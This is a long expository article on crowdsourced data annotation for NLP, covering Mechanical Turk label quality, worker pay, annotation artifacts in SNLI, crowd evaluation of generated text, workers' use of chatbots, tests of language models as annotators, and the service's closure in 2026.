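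The 2008 votes fit this pattern only after Beigman Klebanov and Beigman added a second kind of worker to their model. Their best estimate was that about a fifth of the 2008 workers answered yes 74% of the time, regardless of the sentences' content. A worker model can discount these workers' votes, but it helps much less when careful workers are evenly split on an item. This may be why the model that allowed only for item difficulty did no better than a majority vote. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman recommended removing evenly split items from test sets.

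Researchers kept using the 2008 labels long after this. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024) tests its model on the entailment set. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation* (2023) cites three comparisons, from 2013 and 2017, that placed Dawid and Skene's method among the best. However, the 2008 sets are a limited test of such methods. Two of the three are too easy to separate good methods from poor ones, and Paun and colleagues noted that most of the workers who labeled them were highly skilled.

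### Harder tasks

Fort and colleagues cited *Anveshan* (Bhardwaj, Passonneau and colleagues, 2010) as contradicting the 2008 result on word senses. Bhardwaj and colleagues concluded that a few trained annotators were better than a larger number of untrained workers for words with an average of 9.5 senses. Snow and colleagues had used three senses for "president". The 9.5 average covers all ten words in the *Anveshan* project, but only the adjectives "fair", "long" and "quiet" went to Mechanical Turk.

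| Word | Senses | Agreement, 5 or 6 trained annotators | Agreement, about 14 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| fair | 10 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| long | 9 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| quiet | 6 | 0.49 | 0.08 |

The scores are Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The workers' agreement on "quiet" was close to chance. Bhardwaj and colleagues also searched for any subset of workers who agreed as well as the same number of trained annotators. They found one, five workers who scored 0.61 on "fair".

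These figures measure agreement between workers, whereas Snow and colleagues had claimed that combined labels were accurate. When there are many senses to choose from, combined labels can be accurate even if workers seldom agree. Suppose each of 14 workers picks the right one of nine senses 40% of the time and spreads the other answers evenly over the remaining eight. Any two workers would then agree on only about a fifth of the items, but the right sense would usually get the most votes. Bhardwaj and colleagues' figures show that individual workers were unreliable on these words. They did not combine the workers' labels and score them against a gold standard, so they did not test whether a vote would have been reliable.

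Rebecca Passonneau, one of the co-authors, later defended the use of Mechanical Turk workers. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), she and Carpenter argued that high agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels. They applied a worker model to word senses labelled on Mechanical Turk, and obtained a measure of certainty for each label at less than half the cost of the conventional method. The data they released, the *MASC Word Sense Sentence Corpus, Crowdsourced subset*, cover 45 words, with up to 1,000 sentences per word. Each sentence has labels from up to 25 workers, which reduces the savings from using cheap labour.

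Gillick and Liu (2010), in *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, found a problem that extra labels would probably not solve. They had workers score summaries that eight programs had written on 44 news topics. Experts had already scored the same summaries for a 2009 contest. Two workers scored each summary from 1 to 10, at seven cents a time, for a total of $55. One of the eight programs was a baseline that copied the opening sentences of the most recent article, up to 100 words. Experts ranked it first for the quality of its language but sixth overall, while workers ranked it first on both.

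Noise was part of the problem. Two workers' overall scores for the same summary differed by 2.4 points on average, and Gillick and Liu rejected nearly 30% of the work because people had finished in under 25 seconds. But Gillick and Liu doubted that more workers would recover the experts' ranking, because the workers seemed to confuse how well a summary read with how much it covered.

The design may have contributed, since workers never saw the original articles and had to judge coverage from two summaries written by experts. Gillick and Liu suggested trying the Pyramid method, in which judges check a summary for particular facts instead of giving it an overall mark. *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids* (2019) adapted that method for crowd workers.

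### Pay

Fort and colleagues objected mainly to the treatment of workers. They put average earnings on Mechanical Turk below $2 an hour, and cited a 2009 survey that found $1.25. Workers had no union to take up their complaint if a requester refused to pay them.

The word-similarity task of 2008 shows how low the rates could be. It paid two cents for 30 judgements. At five seconds each, these would take two and a half minutes, which works out at 48 cents an hour. To earn $2 an hour, a worker would have had to finish all 30 in 36 seconds. (Callison-Burch and Dredze credit the 2008 workers with more than 140 hours of effort, but that figure is the waiting time.)

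Requesters often assumed that workers did the tasks to pass the time. The evidence on this came largely from a survey by Panos Ipeirotis, who studied the Mechanical Turk market and paid 1,000 workers ten cents each to answer questions about themselves. Of those who responded, 47% lived in the United States and 34% in India. Callison-Burch and Dredze used the survey to answer the charge that the site was a digital sweatshop.

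| Reason for working (more than one allowed) | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| To spend free time fruitfully and get cash | 70% | 60% |
| Secondary income, such as money for hobbies | 60% | 37% |
| The tasks are fun | 40% | 20% |
| To kill time | 33% | 5% |
| Unemployed or working part-time | 30% | 27% |
| Primary income, such as for bills and groceries | 15% | 27% |

Most respondents spent less than eight hours a week on the site and earned less than $10 a week from it. Fort and colleagues drew on the same survey but concluded that about 20% of workers relied on Mechanical Turk as their main source of income and did more than a third of all the HITs. The two readings are compatible. The typical worker earned little from the site, but a requester's HITs were much more likely to go to someone who needed the income than the 20% figure suggests.

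Fort and colleagues also estimated how many people were doing the work. Amazon reported over 500,000 registered workers. A tracking site counted 700,000 HITs a week. The researchers multiplied this by 1.7 to include HITs that appeared and disappeared too quickly for the site to record, and by five because several workers usually did each HIT, which gave 5.95 million completed HITs a week. Ipeirotis's 1,000 respondents reported doing between about 139,000 and 395,000 a week in total. At that rate, 15,059 to 42,912 people could do all the work. The researchers also assumed that the busiest fifth did 80% of it, which meant that 3,011 to 8,582 people did most of the work.

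These figures are more precise than the method justifies. The factor of five was Ipeirotis's guess, and with a factor of two the range for all active workers would be about 6,000 to 17,000. But the active workforce would have to be many times larger than the estimate to approach 500,000. Fort and colleagues concluded that an oversupply of labour could not explain the low pay, because requesters were struggling to find enough workers for large jobs or for particular languages.

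They blamed requesters' belief that higher pay did not produce better work. Some evidence supported this belief. Gillick and Liu had to reject more work at ten cents a summary than at seven, and Callison-Burch and Dredze suspected that an unusually generous $1 had attracted people who could not read Urdu to an Urdu translation task. Fort and colleagues replied that requesters could not reliably tell good workers from cheats, so they offered everyone a price suited to the cheats, and good workers eventually left. If so, better screening would make higher pay worthwhile. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman got slightly better entailment labels with higher pay and an entry requirement, which is consistent with this explanation, though pay may have had nothing to do with the improvement. Whether higher pay improves the labels is a separate question from whether 48 cents an hour is fair.

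Callison-Burch and Dredze advised requesters to try a HIT themselves and then give it to a friend outside the field, partly to find out how long it took and set a fair price. They also mentioned Turkopticon, a browser add-on that let workers rate requesters on fairness and prompt payment.

Fort and colleagues also warned that if NLP researchers kept boasting about how little their data cost, funding agencies would come to treat Mechanical Turk prices as normal and stop paying for trained annotators. They named no project that had lost money for this reason. In the only funding dispute they reported, a university's legal department had refused to let researchers spend grants on Mechanical Turk because it feared that long-serving workers would claim to be employees and demand health benefits.

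## 2015 to 2026: datasets written by workers, language models as annotators, and the closure of Mechanical Turk

Snow and colleagues had asked workers to label existing text. By 2015 researchers also wanted workers to write the text. They were training neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting very many internal settings, and these needed far more examples than experts had produced. The collections from the textual entailment contests held fewer than a thousand sentence pairs each. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) used Mechanical Turk to produce 570,152 pairs. They called the task natural language inference, and the dataset became known as Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI).

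### Workers as writers

Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". Each of the worker's captions was paired with the original, and the three pairs were labelled entailment, neutral and contradiction, respectively. About 2,500 workers contributed.

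Captions helped with an old problem in entailment data. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. When two sentences describe one photograph, a reader can usually assume that they refer to the same things.

Every pair came with a label because its writer had set out to produce a particular kind of caption, such as a false one. Bowman and colleagues checked about 10% of the pairs by asking four other workers to label each one. They found some random guessing in an early batch, deleted it, and restricted the checking to about 30 trusted workers. The writer's label counted as a fifth vote, and any label with at least three votes became the gold label.

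All five votes agreed on 58.3% of the checked pairs. The gold label matched the writer's on 91.2% and differed on 6.8%, and 2.0% had no majority. The other nine-tenths of the dataset has only the writer's label, so if those pairs resemble the checked ones, roughly 9% of their labels would lack majority support. SNLI's gold standard was the majority vote of the workers, with no expert involved, unlike the 2008 gold standard, which came from outside Mechanical Turk.

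Other large datasets were built the same way. Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) write in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* that workers for SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, read a passage and wrote examples based on it. MultiNLI reused the SNLI procedure but took the first sentence of each pair from a wider range of written and spoken American English, according to *Lost in Inference* (2024). It contains 433,000 pairs, according to *Multi-Scales Data Augmentation Approach In Natural Language Inference For Artifacts Mitigation* (2022).

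### Clues in the writing

A reader can't tell whether "There are animals outdoors" follows from another sentence without reading that other sentence. A program that receives only the second sentence of each pair should therefore do no better than one that always gives the most common label, which is right 34.3% of the time on SNLI. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier using only the words and pairs of adjacent words in the second sentences. It was right 67.0% of the time on SNLI. On MultiNLI's two test sets it was right 53.9% and 52.3% of the time, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

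The classifier had picked up annotation artifacts, which are patterns that arose because workers wrote quickly and reused the same few tricks. An easy way to make a caption false is to deny something, so "nobody", "no" and "nothing" were signs of a contradiction. So were "sleeping", which rules out nearly any other activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. To write a true caption, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "animal" or "instrument". To write a possibly true caption, they added a plausible detail, so "tall", "sad" and "because" were signs of a neutral one. Longer sentences were also more likely to be neutral, and half of those with at least 12 words or punctuation marks were.

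The instructions may have caused some of this. Their one example of a true caption contained "animals" and "outdoors", two of the clearest signs of entailment in the finished dataset. Their example of a possibly true caption added a purpose, "to catch a stick", as workers often did.

Voting cannot remove this fault, because the labels are right. One SNLI pair has a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, followed by "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". However many workers or linguists voted on this pair, they would correctly call it a contradiction. Majority votes and worker models correct wrong labels on individual items, but an artifact is a property of the whole collection. Suppose the three kinds of pair are equally common, and "sleeping" appears in 3% of contradictions and in 0.2% of each of the other two kinds. A program that answers "contradiction" whenever it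 finds the word will be right in 88% of those cases (3 out of 3.4), even if every label in the dataset is correct.

Deleting the offending pairs is not a simple remedy either. Gururangan and colleagues pointed out that removing every contradiction containing "no" would make the word a sign of the other two labels.

They also retested three of the best programs of the time. The strongest was right on 86.5% of SNLI's test pairs, including 93.4% of those the second-sentence classifier had got right and 72.7% of the others. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that researchers had overestimated progress on the task. The second group may also contain more difficult inferences and more doubtful labels, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much the programs relied on artifacts. But SNLI is a poor measure of whether a program can do the task, because a program can score 67% on it without seeing the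 first sentence.

Nangia and colleagues tested whether a better procedure would lead workers to write better examples. They randomly assigned workers on Mechanical Turk to four ways of writing multiple-choice questions about a passage, and collected about 1,500 questions from each. One group only wrote questions, and a second also explained the reasoning each question required. The other two groups took a tutorial and then worked through several rounds with feedback, and only the better writers advanced. Experts graded every round for one of these groups. For the other, experts did most of the grading only at the start, and then promoted workers took over.

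| Procedure | Cost per question | Program's accuracy without the question | People's lead over a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | $1.75 | 69.9% | 7.0 points |
| Writing with explanations | $2.00 | 57.9% | 5.5 points |
| Feedback mostly from workers | $5.00 | 57.7% | 9.7 points |
| Feedback from experts | $3.76 | 52.0% | 13.9 points |

The third column gives the accuracy of a program that received the passage and the four possible answers but not the question. Guessing would score 25%. The last column covers questions on which all checkers agreed. A larger lead means the questions were harder for the program but still clear to people.

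Expert feedback worked best on both measures. Writing explanations did not make the questions harder, and about 48 of the 100 explanations that Nangia and colleagues inspected were copies or near-copies of others. Workers were also unreliable graders, with an agreement of 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, compared with 0.65 for the experts. Questions written under the expert procedure still contained clues to the answers. A program that received the question and answers but no passage scored about 42% whether or not experts had trained the writers.

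Costs had risen a good deal since 2008, when Snow and colleagues paid a tenth of a cent for an entailment label. Nangia and colleagues, who aimed to pay at least $15 an hour, spent $3.76 per question, or $4.23 including the experts' time.

### Judging text written by machines

Researchers also hired workers to judge the output of programs, which became harder as the programs improved. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) had three workers rate each of 400 story openings from 1 to 5 on several qualities. People wrote 200 of the openings, and GPT-2, an early language model whose prose was grammatical but often incoherent, wrote the other 200. The workers all came from English-speaking countries and had approval rates above 90% and at least 1,000 accepted HITs. Three English teachers rated the same openings.

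| Raters | Writer | Coherence | Relevance to the prompt | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, one story at a time | people | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.37 to 3.73 |
| Workers, one story at a time | GPT-2 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Workers, both stories together | people | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| Workers, both stories together | GPT-2 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
| Teachers, one story at a time | people | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
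| Teachers, one story at a time | GPT-2 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

The ranges in the first row come from repeating the task on three days with different workers. Depending on the day, a researcher could have concluded that GPT-2's stories were more likable than people's. The teachers rated GPT-2's stories well below people's on all three qualities. Workers did the same once they saw a human story next to the machine's, so they could tell the difference but had no consistent sense of what a 3 or a 4 meant. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a scale, and most workers rated only one or two.

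Some workers hardly read the stories. On average, about 42% of the ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story, while the teachers averaged 70 seconds on the human-written stories. Using workers also didn't save much money. At wages meant to be at least $14 an hour, rating 200 stories cost $144 with workers and $187.50 with teachers.

In 2009 Callison-Burch found that five workers could rank translations about as well as experts. But in a 2020 contest, crowd workers compared Chinese-to-English translations with a reference translation and rated one by a professional human translator last of nine. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators mark every error in the same material. By that measure the same human translation came second of ten, behind another human translation. Freitag and colleagues suggest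 that quick ratings by inexperienced people can be informative when translations are bad, but that the raters' noise and bias hide the differences between good ones.

Companies nevertheless used workers' judgements to train chatbots. Workers choose the better of two replies, and the company trains its model to produce the kind of reply they prefer. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Mechanical Turk workers supplied about 80% of the data for one of Anthropic's early chatbots. Roughly 20 prolific workers also accounted for about 80% of the data, so the workforce was closer to a small regular staff than to an anonymous crowd. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a comparable project at OpenAI, which did not use Mechanical Turk. OpenAI instead hired about 40 contractors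 through the freelance site Upwork and the data firm Scale AI, and screened them with a test.

### Workers who used language models

Chatbots soon gave workers a way to finish writing tasks faster. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) tried to measure how many workers were using them. Around 1 June 2023, they paid workers on Mechanical Turk $1 each to summarise the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words. They chose a task that is tedious for people but easy for a chatbot. After removing duplicates, they had 46 summaries from 44 workers.

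To identify the machine-written summaries, they trained a classifier on summaries that workers had written for an earlier study, before chatbots were available, and on 320 that they generated with ChatGPT. It correctly classified 99% of the summaries held back from training. It rated 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as more likely than not to be machine-written, and 15 of them (33%) as at least 98% likely to be, which gave the published estimate of 33 to 46%. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence intervals were wide, from 20% to 45% for the lower figure and from 31% to 61% for the higher.

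Keystroke records provided a partial check on the classifier. Workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier marked all five as human. Of the 13 pasted summaries that had little text in common with the abstract, it marked 10 as machine-written even at the stricter threshold. This is consistent with workers pasting from a chatbot, although five typed summaries are too few to show how often the classifier marks human writing as machine-written.

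*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a larger follow-up, found similar rates of language model use on Prolific, a rival site aimed at researchers. Among 168 workers in July 2023, the estimates ranged from 33% to 35%. The team then divided another 720 workers among nine versions of the task. The estimated rate was 27.6% with no restrictions, and 15.9% when the team directly asked workers not to use a language model and showed them the abstract as an image so that they could not copy it.

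The machine-written summaries kept more of the abstracts' essential keywords (40% compared with 31%) but were also more alike. This similarity is a more serious problem for anyone combining several workers' answers than for someone who only wants good summaries, because workers who consult the same chatbot may make the same mistakes. Neither study covered tasks in which workers only choose a label, where a chatbot saves less effort.

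### When a model can replace an annotator

If workers were passing tasks to a language model, requesters could use the model themselves and pay less. In 2023 Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli published *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, and many researchers began using language models to label data. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, cite that paper as evidence that models do better than crowd workers in some cases. They also complain that many studies never checked whether the model's labels agreed with people's, and that nobody had set a standard for how much agreement was enough.

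Their test needs at least three people and a sample of 50 to 100 items, and assumes that there is no gold standard.

1. Leave out one annotator, and compare that person's label for each item with the labels of the others.
2. Compare the model's label with the same people's labels.
3. Count the share of items on which the model agrees with them at least as well as the person does, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
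4. Decide whether the model's share is higher, after an allowance for its lower cost.
5. Repeat for every annotator. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Writing ρ for each share and ε for the allowance, the model wins against a person if a statistical test supports

ρ(model) > ρ(person) − ε

For example, suppose that on 100 items the model agrees better with the others on 20, the left-out person agrees better on 12, and they tie on 68. Counting ties for both, the model's share is 88% and the person's is 80%. A lead of eight points on 100 items could easily be chance, so the model would not win without an allowance, but it would with an allowance of 10 points.

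Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, with four ways of prompting each model. On nine of the datasets, at least one combination of model and prompt passed. Any one combination that a researcher chose in advance would be less likely to pass.

The procedure closely resembles the main experiment of 2008, which also left out one expert at a time. But Snow and colleagues then asked how many workers it took to match that expert. Calderon and colleagues test a single model's labels, and the methods they tried for combining several answers did not improve results the way adding examples to the prompt did. The standard also depends on who is on the panel. A model that passes against crowd workers is about as good as one crowd worker, and in 2008 one crowd worker did not match an expert. If most of the panel misreads the instructions, a model that misreads them in the same way will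 do well.

The test also requires the same people to label every item, which rarely happened on Mechanical Turk. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed this requirement, which 11 of their 20 datasets did not meet. Their method repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much agreement changes. By default, the model passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%. For example, if people's agreement is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, their disagreement is 0.40. Disagreement may then rise to 0.44, so agreement with the model included must be at least 0.56.

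Omar and colleagues ran the test on 18 models with text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%) with a standard prompt, and in 95 (47%) with the best of five prompting methods for each model. Success depended mainly on the task, and in many of the passing cases the model's labels raised agreement instead of merely preserving it. About 100 items were often enough to decide whether a model passed, so a requester in late 2026 can test a model fairly cheaply, but still has to pay several people to label those items.

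### The closure

Amazon stopped accepting new customers for Mechanical Turk on 30 July 2026. Existing customers could keep using the service, but Amazon would add no new features, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*. On 25 August, CNBC reported that the service would shut down, and it closed on 30 September. Requesters had until 30 October to approve finished work and pay bonuses, and transaction records were to stay available until 28 January 2027, according to AlternativeTo's *Amazon Mechanical Turk will permanently close on September 30, 2026* (2026).

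Amazon said in its notice only that the decision followed "an assessment", and published no other statement at the time, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*.

In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Krystal Kauffman (2026), who had relied on Mechanical Turk as a full-time job, accused Amazon of building a business on exploiting workers and abandoning them when it no longer needed them. Kauffman began in 2015, when remote jobs were much rarer, after an illness that made it necessary to work from home. Many others on the site were single parents, carers or people with disabilities who faced similar barriers to ordinary employment. Amazon and its supporters had argued over the years that Mechanical Turk was never meant to provide a full-time job, and others said that workers chose to accept the low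 pay, but Kauffman wrote, "I had no meaningful choice."
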